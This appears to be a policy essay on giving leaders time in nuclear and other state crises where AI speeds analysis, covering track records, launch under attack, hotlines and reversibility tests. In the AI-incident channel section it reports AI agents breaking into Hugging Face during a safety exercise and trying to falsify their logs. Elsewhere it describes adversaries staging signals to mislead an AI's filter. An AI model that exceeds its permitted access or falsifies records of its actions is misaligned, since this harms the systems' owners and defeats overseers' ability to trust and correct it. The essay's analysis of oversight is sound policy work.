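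Talbert wants military doctrine to state when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. His proposal would help most where designers know which alternatives matter. In a political crisis, the system may leave out an option that nobody thought to require, such as a trade involving missiles in Turkey.

An opponent could also exploit the filter. Talbert cites accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real equipment, and one side lost about half its force. A government that knew what information its rival's software selected as important could stage signs of an attack, or of calm, for the rival's leader to read.

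### When a leader should defer

Despite these risks, a leader might be right to defer. Suppose an AI system had forecast military attacks for ten years, had been right more often than the intelligence services, and had stated levels of confidence that matched its accuracy. If she had ten minutes to decide and no way to check its reasoning, its record would be her best evidence about whom to believe, and a better guide than her instinct.

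Her human advisers also set a low standard. In 1962 the CIA underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba by a factor of four. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, scored political experts' forecasts over two decades and found that they were often no more accurate than simple rules such as expecting present trends to continue. Tiredness and fear also impair people's thinking, but don't affect software.

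The difficulty is that such a record hardly exists for the events that matter most. If a system has made no mistakes in a number of independent cases, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of cases

The makers of a system would need about 300 crises between nuclear powers without a mistake to show that it errs in fewer than 1 percent of them. The world has not had nearly that many. Similarly, a warning system that has raised no false alarm in 30 years could still raise one every ten years on average. Since no nuclear attack happened in those years, the record would not show whether the system would recognise a real one.

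Developers could test an AI on historical crises instead, but a language model's training data probably includes how they ended. Luck also affects how crises end, so the outcome would not show which advice was right. A fairer test would use crises that began after the model's training ended, give it only the reports that officials had at the time, and store its answers before anyone knew the result.

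A recommendation to a leader usually combines several judgements, and some of them are much easier to test than others:

| What the leader needs to know | How often reality provides an answer | What a record could show |
|---|---|---|
| Is this object a missile? | Often, from missile tests and space launches | How often the system errs in peacetime |
| Will this exercise turn into an attack within a month? | Perhaps several times a year | After some years, whether its probabilities are reliable |
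| Will the adversary back down if we strike? | Almost never | Very little |

Comparing the AI with human advisers would require both to answer the same questions with the same information and deadline. If the AI were right 80 percent of the time and the humans 70 percent, establishing the difference with reasonable confidence would take up to about 300 questions. An intelligence agency that recorded a dozen forecasts a month could collect that many in about two years, as long as it included ordinary questions about troop movements and ceasefires as well as questions about major crises.

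A leader could therefore have good reason to accept an AI's judgement that an object is a missile but no reason to accept its advice on how to respond. A hurried briefing may combine the two into one recommendation, and the AI's success at identifying missiles can lead the leader to trust its advice more than is justified. The Patriot battery's success against a ballistic missile may have created similarly undeserved trust before the battery fired at the Tornado.

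A system's good record can also make people worse at catching its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A leader who sensibly defers to such a system in ordinary matters may have lost the habit of questioning it by the time it is wrong in a crisis.

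## Arrangements that give leaders more time in military crises

A government can give its leader more time without changing any AI system. It can postpone her deadline for acting or help her staff find out sooner what is happening. Rules of procedure can also stop her from deciding earlier than she must.

The gains in this table are rough estimates for a nuclear power with submarines at sea:

| Arrangement | Effect on the decision-time subtraction | Rough gain | Status |
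|---|---|---|---|
| Forces that survive a first strike | Longer warning time | Hours to weeks | Exists |
| No launch under attack | Longer warning time | Hours to weeks | British practice, only proposed for the United States and Russia |
| Missiles off alert | Carrying out the order takes too long for launch under attack | Hours to weeks | Partly done in 1991 |
| Direct line between capitals | Shorter assessment | Hours in a slow crisis, almost nothing in a missile alert | Exists since 1963 |
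| US-China channel for AI incidents | Shorter assessment | Unknown | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Required consultation before first use | A minimum decision time | Hours or days | Proposed |
| A second person's consent | Uses up decision time | None | Tried between allies and dropped, proposed for US presidents |
| Waiting listed as an option | None | None, but reveals time that already exists | Proposed |
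| Human judgement before the AI's | Slightly longer assessment | None | Tested in laboratories |
| Promise of human control | None | None | Exists as political statements |

### Forces that survive an attack

If all of a country's nuclear weapons were in silos, its leader would have only until shortly before the enemy's warheads landed to decide whether to fire them. A submarine that the enemy can't find can still fire the next day or the next week. A leader with such submarines can let an attack land, find out who launched it and how large it was, and then decide what to do.

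Britain has kept a missile submarine at sea since 1969, and since 1998 its submarines have carried all of its own nuclear weapons. The government said in 1998 that the submarine at sea would normally need several days' notice to fire. Each new prime minister also writes letters by hand, telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can spend days on these letters, but has to write them without knowing who will have attacked or why.

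Survivable forces are expensive. The United States is replacing its 14 missile submarines with 12 new ones for well over $100 billion. Surviving weapons are also useless if the attack has destroyed the communications needed to order their use or killed everyone authorized to give the order. The United States keeps aircraft that can relay orders to submarines, but a leader who waits still runs some risk of losing contact with them. She has hours or days to decide instead of minutes, but she can't know exactly how long.

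Some analysts also fear that AI will eventually find submarines by combining data from many ocean sensors. But an attacker would have to locate nearly all of them at once, and a government that saw its submarines becoming easier to find would probably have years to adapt.

Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles than the United States does, and usually has fewer submarines at sea, so its leaders could lose more of their arsenal by waiting to confirm an attack. American submarines give only the American president more time during a false alarm. Americans therefore have an interest in the survival of Russian forces, although American war planners have spent decades preparing to destroy them.

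### Giving up launch under attack

The United States has had missile submarines since 1960 and still keeps the option to launch its land-based missiles under attack. A president could remove that option from the war plan without changing the missiles themselves. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to keep the ability to launch under attack but look for ways to reduce its role, because a surprise disarming strike had become very unlikely.

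Waiting settles whether a warning was real, because no missiles land in a false alarm. A president who waited out the half-hour flight time would learn the truth without having to check a computer's conclusion or understand how the computer reached it. This would be especially valuable if an AI system had combined all the sensor data into one picture and left officers with nothing to compare it to.

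Launching early saves the land-based missiles from destruction, but it doesn't stop the warheads already on their way. Losing those missiles is the main military disadvantage of waiting. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 99 times as bad as losing them, then by the threshold formula from the first section, leaders should launch only when the probability of a real attack exceeds 99 percent. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher.

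Defenders of launch under attack answer that the threat to launch deters an attack. If Russia knew that the United States would wait, it might be tempted to destroy the roughly 400 American land-based missiles, which would take about 800 warheads at two per silo. But Russia would then face retaliation from the submarines, and as long as the land-based missiles could launch within minutes, it could never be sure that a president would keep the promise to wait.

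That uncertainty helps deterrence, but it also means a frightened president could abandon the policy and make the kind of two- or three-minute decision it was meant to prevent.

### Taking missiles off alert

Technicians can make a hasty launch physically impossible. How long it then takes to launch depends on what they do:

| Step | Rough time to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Aim the missiles at the open ocean | Seconds or minutes |
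| Open a safety switch inside each silo, so that the engine cannot ignite | Hours, because crews have to visit the silos |
| Remove the warheads and store them elsewhere | Weeks |

These steps can give a leader more time to decide by making launch under attack impossible. Suppose she has 30 minutes of warning and her crews need ten hours to ready the missiles. They can't launch before impact, so nobody can press her to order it. She still has to decide whether to retaliate with the forces that survive, but she has much longer for that. Subtracting the ten hours from the warning time gives a decision time far below zero, but that figure applies only to launching before impact.

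Both superpowers took some of their nuclear forces off alert at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers off daily alert, along with 450 older missiles that were due for retirement. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later by standing down Soviet bombers and about 500 missiles. They did this without a treaty, though relations were unusually good at the time. Both countries kept most of their other land-based missiles ready to launch. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this was mostly symbolic because crews could restore the targets almost at once.

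Critics of taking missiles off alert fear that a crisis would start a race to put them back on. Suppose each side has 400 missiles off alert and can ready 40 a day. If one side starts two days before the other, it will have 80 missiles ready before the other has any, so each may feel that it has to start first. The preparations would then impose new deadlines on leaders, as mobilisation did in July 1914.

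The danger of this race would depend on what a head start could achieve. Eighty missiles could destroy many silos but not the submarines at sea, so a government with survivable submarines could still retaliate even if it were two days late. The race would also last days rather than minutes, giving leaders time to talk. A country whose submarines are few or easy to find would have much more reason to worry. Governments that want to lower alert levels should therefore first make sure that enough of their forces can survive an attack.

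Inspectors would also have to confirm that missiles were off alert, and the arrangements for such inspections have been collapsing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint declaration, published by China Military as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention alert levels or set a date for the dialogue.

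### Direct lines between capitals

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 took about half a day to reach Washington. The following June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August 1963. It carried typed messages instead of speech, so each side could translate carefully and think before answering. A direct line makes assessment faster because each government can ask the other what it is doing instead of working it out from photographs. It can also help the other side withdraw a deadline it has set.

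The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious test during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying to help the ship and not to join the war. Without that message, Soviet officers who saw the aircraft on radar would have had to guess their purpose.

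The hotline between Washington and Moscow was less useful after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Jimmy Carter sent a protest, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Carter thought Brezhnev was lying. A message from an opponent is only another piece of evidence, and the opponent can use it to deceive or to gain time.

The hotline adds almost nothing for a president with three minutes to decide, because translating a message and waiting for an answer would take too long, and a real attacker would deny the attack anyway. It becomes more useful if the president has already decided to wait rather than launch under attack, since half an hour is enough for a few short messages.

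A line also has to stay open in a crisis. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended its line with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they have made little use of it since. A government can easily show its anger by refusing to talk, so a line between leaders is most likely to be cut off when they need it most. A line staffed by duty officers might last longer, because answering it would not look like a political concession.

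American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. Their governments had agreed in September to finish preparing a memorandum on the subject. The Pentagon gave no details of anything the officials had settled.

### The channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to create a channel for incidents involving AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither announcement defines "incident".

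The channel could matter if an AI agent broke into another country's computers without orders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick, credible explanation could save the victim's staff days of investigation and might stop a leader from retaliating in the meantime.

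But a government can't explain an incident until it knows what happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Washington could not have sent Beijing a reliable explanation until OpenAI had worked out what the agents had done and told US officials.

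Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. He also thinks they would need technical staff for this work and an agreement on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. She wants both leaders to learn quickly of any incident that affects the control of nuclear weapons.

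A dishonest government could call a deliberate attack an accident, just as Brezhnev could give a false reason for an invasion. Technical staff could partly guard against this by exchanging logs that the other side could compare with its own. But logs may reveal secrets about a country's AI systems, and agents can falsify them. According to the same Reuters report, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs.

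By mid-November the channel was still little more than an agreement to set one up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November.

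### Rules that slow a leader down

Many decisions about nuclear weapons have no physical deadline. If the United States were fighting a conventional war and the president considered using a nuclear weapon first, he could usually take another day. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command and one of the researchers behind the Iran survey, told NTI in *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* that in such cases the president should at least have to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council. He sees "little benefit to sole presidential authority in situations that are not time critical".

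The rule would make the president use some of the time he has, though it would not lengthen the warning time. It could delay an attack by hours or days, during which the plan might leak and the enemy might move or strike first. That delay is a real disadvantage if the target is a mobile missile launcher. But if the reason for using a weapon that could kill 100,000 people would no longer be convincing after a day's discussion, it is probably not good enough.

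A president who wanted to avoid the discussion could declare the situation urgent. A tighter rule could define urgency by facts that other people can check, such as reports from two different kinds of sensor that missiles are in flight.

The value of consultation also depends on who is consulted. McDermott argues that leaders with personal control of their countries are less likely to think analytically, because they don't have to persuade a wider governing coalition. A duty to consult gives a leader people to persuade, but it achieves little if they are all loyalists who are afraid to disagree.

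A stricter rule would let a second person block the order. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. In July 1945, Britain consented to their use against Japan, and the two governments dropped the requirement in January 1948. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check unusual orders with him first. He had no legal power to insist on this, and the arrangement ended when Nixon left office.

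The best-known case of a second person's refusal occurred on a Soviet submarine near Cuba on 27 October 1962. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on board, helped calm him down. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing. If the account is right, a second opinion can matter a great deal, though much depended in this case on Arkhipov being aboard that particular submarine.

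In 2018 the American scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before any nuclear first strike, the secretary of defense should certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill that would require a declaration of war before a first strike, but it has never passed.

The usual objection to such rules is that a president under attack may not be able to reach the second person in time. Most proposals therefore apply only to first use and exempt retaliation. Launch under attack would normally count as retaliation, so a president acting on a false alarm would not have to consult anyone. The rules would protect least against the most hurried decision, unless the government also gave up launch under attack.

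### Rules about what a leader sees

Other rules would change the briefing and add almost no time to it. One would require officers to present waiting as an option, since survey respondents refused to launch more often when the list included "do not launch". It would also help to include the consequences of waiting, such as "If the attack is real, we will lose up to 400 missiles, and our submarines will still be able to retaliate tomorrow." A president can read that in ten seconds. The general in the virtual-reality simulation mentioned the missile losses but not that the submarines could still retaliate.

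Officers may object that listing waiting as an option steers the president towards restraint, but leaving it out steers him towards a strike, and no list can be completely neutral. A bigger problem is that in some crises, as in 1962, waiting is attractive only if someone has already prepared something to do in the meantime. If an AI system draws up the options, its designers can at least require it to include waiting and its disadvantages on every list.

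Another rule would make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the experiment with alien patients, this made hurried people follow poor advice less often, but it also slowed them down. In a missile alert, a duty officer could type one line about the direct sensor data while the AI was still processing it, so the rule might add almost no delay. In a slower crisis, the leader could write down which option she favoured and why.

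People who answer before seeing an AI's advice also tend to use less of it when it is good, so the rule could do harm if the system were much better than the officers. The record of officers' first judgements would still be useful, because without it investigators could not later tell how often officers gave way when they disagreed with the system.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

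Two newer American bills would go further. Senator Mark Kelly introduced them in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces and to protect the skills of people who work with AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Congress had passed neither by late November.

The latest promise covers more than nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi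 as saying more generally that AI should always remain under human control, and does not mention military operations.

Such promises have some value because they rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself and give officials in both countries an argument against building one. Leaders give up very little by making them, partly because they want to keep the decision for themselves anyway.

But requiring a human decision doesn't give leaders more time to make it, because the warning time and the work that must be done in that time stay the same. A president who approves an AI's recommendation after 20 seconds has kept the promise of a human decision as fully as one who deliberates for six days. If checking the AI's answer takes up the time the AI saved, as Amoroso and colleagues expect, the president may even have less time to decide than before.

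It is also unclear what the person has to approve. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, one approval could cover the thousand strikes of the Iran war's first day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

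The law may not push leaders to take more time either. Amoroso and colleagues point out that lawyers are far from agreeing on how to treat a state that attacks because it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. A leader who launched on a false AI warning might therefore claim self-defence. Amoroso and colleagues propose clearer displays, defined responsibilities and training against automation bias, ideally set out in a treaty and otherwise in national military manuals. These measures would help people use the time they have better, but most would not give them more time.

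Governments could agree to give their leaders more time to decide. Two governments could promise, for example, that neither would respond to a warning of attack by launching nuclear weapons until a warhead had exploded. Each side would find it hard to verify the other's intention, but inspectors could check some of the steps that make a quick launch impossible. For a leader facing a false alarm, such an agreement would be worth more than a guarantee that she will give the final approval.

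## Which state decisions AI may speed up

Governments also use AI for decisions unrelated to war. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, reports that AI use rose by 148 percent at the US Food and Drug Administration and by 87 percent at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It raises the question of whether governments should bar AI from some decisions, or at least require human oversight of them.

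Slowing every decision would do harm, because a late flood warning can kill people. Two tests, urgency and reversibility, help show where speed is safe. Urgency is how much a government loses by waiting, and reversibility is how fully and easily it can undo a mistaken decision.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out how the two tests fit together while studying environmental damage. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it floods the valley, it can't undo the loss, whatever it later learns about the species that lived there. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about the costs of such losses can justify restricting a project, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

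According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, two 1974 papers established that someone with an all-or-nothing choice should delay an irreversible act if its benefits are uncertain and they may learn more, even when waiting has a downside. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that keeping options open has extra value even for people who care only about average results.

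Suppose an alarm is 95 percent likely to be true. Acting on it gains 10 if it is true and loses 100 if it is false. Waiting costs 1 and reveals the truth, after which the leader acts only if the alarm was real. The numbers are invented:

| Choice | Alarm true (95%) | Alarm false (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, with no way back | +10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait for the truth | +9 | −1 | 8.5 |
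| Act at once, but undo a mistake for a loss of 5 | +10 | −5 | 9.25 |

Waiting beats an irreversible act even though the alarm is very probably true. If the leader can undo a mistake cheaply, acting at once is best. In general, she should act at once if

cost of waiting > probability that the alarm is false × loss from acting on a false alarm

For the irreversible act, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 100, or 5, more than she loses by waiting. For the reversible act, it is only 0.25. The gain of 10 cancels because she gets it either way. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives companies essentially the same advice, which is to invest only when deferring a project costs more than the information they expect to gain by waiting is worth.

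A more accurate AI system can change whether the leader should wait. If only one alarm in 200 were false, the right-hand side would fall to 0.5 and she should act at once. But if the damage from a mistake were 10,000 instead of 100, the right-hand side would rise to 50 with the same accuracy, and she should wait for the check. The more damage a mistake would do, the more accurate the system must be before she can skip the check.

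Waiting is useful only if it brings information. If waiting had just a one in ten chance of revealing the truth, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.5 but add a loss of 1. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, but in a crisis, acting can produce information. The blockade of Cuba showed whether Soviet ships would turn back. An air strike would have destroyed the missiles, making it impossible to find out whether Khrushchev would remove them.

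The theory is less settled for questions of how much to do, such as how many reservists to call up. Some economists have found cases where expecting to learn more justifies a larger commitment now. In one, a firm has to buy machines before it knows its product's price, but can hire workers afterwards. Whether it should buy fewer machines depends partly on how easily workers can replace them. Narain and colleagues argue that true exceptions are rare. Still, a government that expects better information next week might sensibly move more aircraft into a region today if that gives it more choices later.

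### How common decisions compare

A state decision requires people to detect a problem, analyse it, draft the options or orders, and carry out what the leader chooses. AI may speed up some of this work while the choice itself stays slow enough for a person to hear an objection and change her mind. That might take an hour for a bank loan and weeks for a decision to go to war.

| Combination | Decision | What AI may speed up | Choice that stays slow |
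|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, reversible | Cutting off an attacked network | Detection, analysis, execution | How long hospitals or ports stay offline |
| Urgent, reversible | Emergency loan to a bank | Detection, analysis, drafting | Whether to rescue the bank or close it |
| Urgent, reversible | Evacuation order | Detection, analysis, drafting, readying buses | Whether to order people out |
| Can wait, reversible | Sanctions | Analysis, drafting, execution | Whether to impose them, and what would end them |
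| Can wait, hard to reverse | Mobilisation | Detection, analysis, drafting smaller alternatives | Whether to call up troops |
| Can wait, hard to reverse | Strike on another state's territory | Detection, analysis, looking for reasons not to strike | Whether to strike |
| Can wait, hard to reverse | First use of nuclear weapons | Detection, analysis | Whether to use them |
| Urgent, hard to reverse | Missile interception | Everything, within limits that people set beforehand | What the limits are |
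| Urgent, hard to reverse | Nuclear launch under attack | Detection, analysis | Whether to launch, and whether to keep the option |

The case for letting software act alone is strongest when a network is under attack, because malicious code can spread through a ministry in minutes and staff can reconnect a computer that was cut off by mistake. The case weakens as more systems are disconnected. Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems after an attack in May 2021, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. An AI might reasonably isolate one infected server, but a person should decide whether to switch off the computer systems of a country's hospitals.

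An agency that automates an urgent action should also automate its reversal, and rehearse both. In January 2018, an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent residents an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. The state had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction.

In a bank run, the central bank can lend against collateral and get its money back later. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion for the next day. The bank had too little collateral in place at the Federal Reserve to borrow what it needed, and regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Software could have valued the collateral and drafted the loan faster. Deciding whether to rescue a failing bank is different, because a closed bank rarely reopens and a rescue can encourage other banks to take risks.

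Evacuations are only partly reversible. People can go home if a storm turns away, but around a hundred people died in connection with the evacuation before Hurricane Rita in 2005, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire. Many of the evacuees came from Houston, which escaped the worst of the storm.

AI could help most with the decision to evacuate a city by making the evacuation itself faster. Suppose dangerous winds will arrive in 36 hours and clearing the city takes 30, so the mayor has 6 hours to decide. If better traffic planning cuts the clearing time to 24 hours, she has 12 hours and can wait for a more accurate forecast.

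Sanctions usually leave time for debate, and a government can lift them. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer, and metal prices jumped. The Treasury relaxed its deadlines within weeks and lifted the sanctions the following January, after the company's main owner gave up control. Once a government has chosen sanctions, it may need to carry them out quickly, because people move their money when they expect a freeze. It can spend a month deciding and then use software to find and block the accounts within an hour.

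For a strike on another state's territory, the best use of faster analysis is to find mistakes, such as the outdated record behind the Minab strike. Executing the strike quickly gives the leader more time to decide, but less time to cancel the order if she regrets it.

### When a decision is urgent and irreversible

On 11 September 2001, the American government had minutes to decide whether to shoot down hijacked airliners. The 9/11 Commission found that Vice President Dick Cheney's authorisation reached the regional air-defence command at 10:31, 28 minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed. Officers there did not pass it on to the fighter pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. At about the same time, Cheney heard that another hijacked aircraft was a few miles away. Believing he had only a minute or two, he authorised fighters to engage what turned out to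 be a medical helicopter.

Governments can handle such decisions in three ways: write rules in advance, delegate within limits, or keep the choice from arising.

If a government writes a rule in peacetime, lawyers, officers and critics have months to examine a choice that a leader would otherwise make in minutes. A 2005 German law let the defence minister order a hijacked passenger plane shot down. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down the next year, ruling that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save other people. The judges also thought that anyone deciding so quickly would often be unsure what was happening on board. Even if the ruling was wrong, Germany was able to debate the question without the time pressure of a hijacking.

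The weakness of advance rules is that the people who write them know less than the people who will apply them. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between open-loop plans, which fix every later step at the start using only what the planner knows then, and closed-loop plans, in which later steps depend on what the planner learns in the meantime. The German railway timetables of 1914 were close to open-loop plans. A rule such as "Fire at any object that descends towards the battery, unless a second radar identifies it as an aircraft" is closer to a closed-loop plan, but it uses only information that its writers thought of. If they overlooked transponder failures, the rule won't account for them.

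Limited delegation goes further, because it lets a commander or a machine make the choice. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences can already complete an engagement without a person, though only within a narrow range of conditions that people have set. These limits matter more than the automation. For example, a ship in waters with no civil air routes might let its system fire without approval, for the next two hours, at small, fast objects that come within five miles. A mistake there would usually waste an interceptor. If the ship sails towards an airport, a mistake under the same permission could kill hundreds of people, so the permission should lapse automatically when the ship crosses a line on the map.

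Delegation is much harder to defend when a mistake would be a catastrophe. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president, so that the United States could retaliate even if Washington was destroyed. But an officer who has lost contact with Washington may also lack the information he needs to tell an attack from a communications failure.

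Avoiding the situation is usually best where a government can afford it. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share. In the numerical example, a leader would get 4.5 on average from acting if unable to wait and 8.5 if able to, so making it possible to wait is worth up to 4 each time the alarm sounds. A bank buys such an option when it places collateral with the central bank in a quiet year, a ministry when it divides its network so that an attack on one part doesn't threaten the rest, and a nuclear power when it builds missile submarines. Politicians can easily put off the expense because it comes years before the benefit.

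Sometimes none of this is in place and the deadline is real, so the leader has to compare acting with letting the chance go. If waiting means losing the whole gain of 10, acting still averages 4.5, which is better than nothing. If a mistake would lose 1,000 instead of 100, acting averages −40.5, and she should let the deadline pass. This assumes that missing a real alarm does no more harm than losing the gain. If acting on a false alarm and missing a real one would both be disastrous, she has to weigh one against the other with whatever evidence she has, and a faster recommendation doesn't improve that evidence.

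### Where the two tests can mislead

A reversible act can provoke an irreversible reply. In July 1941 Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and his officials applied the freeze so strictly that it became an oil embargo. Washington could have resumed sales at any time. But Japan had a limited stock of oil, and its leaders decided to fight before it ran out. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor. Mobilisation is hard to reverse for the same reason. A government can send its reservists home, but its neighbours will still know that it called them up and may act on that. A test of reversibility should therefore cover the likely replies as well as the act.

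Delay can also do irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann studied lakes in which pollution kills off the trout. Even if the water later becomes clean, the trout may never return because another species has taken their place. A government that builds a treatment plant and finds it unnecessary can stop running it, but one that waits may lose the fish permanently. In such cases, keeping options open is a reason to act early. A leader first has to ask which mistake she could still correct, so neither "when in doubt, wait" nor "better safe than sorry" works as a general rule.

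Leaders sometimes present a decision as more urgent than it is. Stern and Wiener (2006) recall in *Precaution Against Terrorism* that, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British government said Iraqi forces could deploy weapons of mass destruction within 45 minutes. That was how long Iraq would supposedly need to ready the weapons, not how long Britain had to decide whether to invade. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of them.

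*Precaution Against Terrorism* also quotes George W. Bush's warning that the final proof might come as a mushroom cloud. This argument from irreversible delay would have been strong if an attack had been likely. Stern and Wiener answer that policies that reduce the chance of missing a threat usually increase the chance of a needless war. *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, adds that advocates of pre-emptive strikes tend to overstate the harm of waiting a few months and underestimate how unpredictable a war is.

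A leader can expose some false deadlines by asking what will become impossible, and when. Someone can check a specific answer, such as "the launcher will move tonight". If the answer is only that the threat is growing, she can probably wait until tomorrow. Even a real deadline may apply to only one option. In the War on the Rocks example of an enemy commander who is secretly discussing a ceasefire, the chance to kill him ends when he leaves for an unknown place, but negotiating with him remains possible.

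Many small reversible decisions can also add up to irreversible harm. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation, much simpler than AI, to claim at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars that some 430,000 welfare recipients did not owe. Each person could in principle challenge the claim, and the government eventually repaid the money, but it could not undo years of distress. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives.

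Small risks can add up in a military crisis if software raises alert levels or jams radars many times a day. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of provoking an attack, the chance of at least one attack after 100 steps is about 63 percent. A government that lets AI carry out small reversible acts should therefore limit how many it may carry out before a person reviews them together.

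The word "irreversible" is also ambiguous. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can go back in time. He distinguishes between keeping one's options open and protecting things that are unique. An evacuation order is reversible by the first standard, since the mayor can withdraw it, but not by the second if someone dies on the road. Treating every possible death as a reason to wait would rule out fast evacuations, which save lives, so leaders have to weigh the possible deaths against the lives saved.

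### Published criteria

Canada has one of the most developed official schemes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems that make or support administrative decisions into four levels:

| Level | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may |
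| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A human must |

Level IV systems also need the Treasury Board's approval to operate. The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the main changes concerned transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability.

Reversibility has less influence in practice than the four levels suggest. Departments determine a system's level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, account for at most 52 of those points, or 31 percent. A system with the maximum impact score would still be at Level II if it scored low enough on everything else, such as its data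 and algorithm.

Departments that do well on separate questions about safeguards may deduct 15 percent from the risk score. A system with 58 percent of the points would drop to about 49 percent, moving from Level III to Level II. Officials who do not know the answer to a question are told to choose the lowest score. The economics of waiting suggests the opposite, because uncertainty about an irreversible harm is a reason for more caution.

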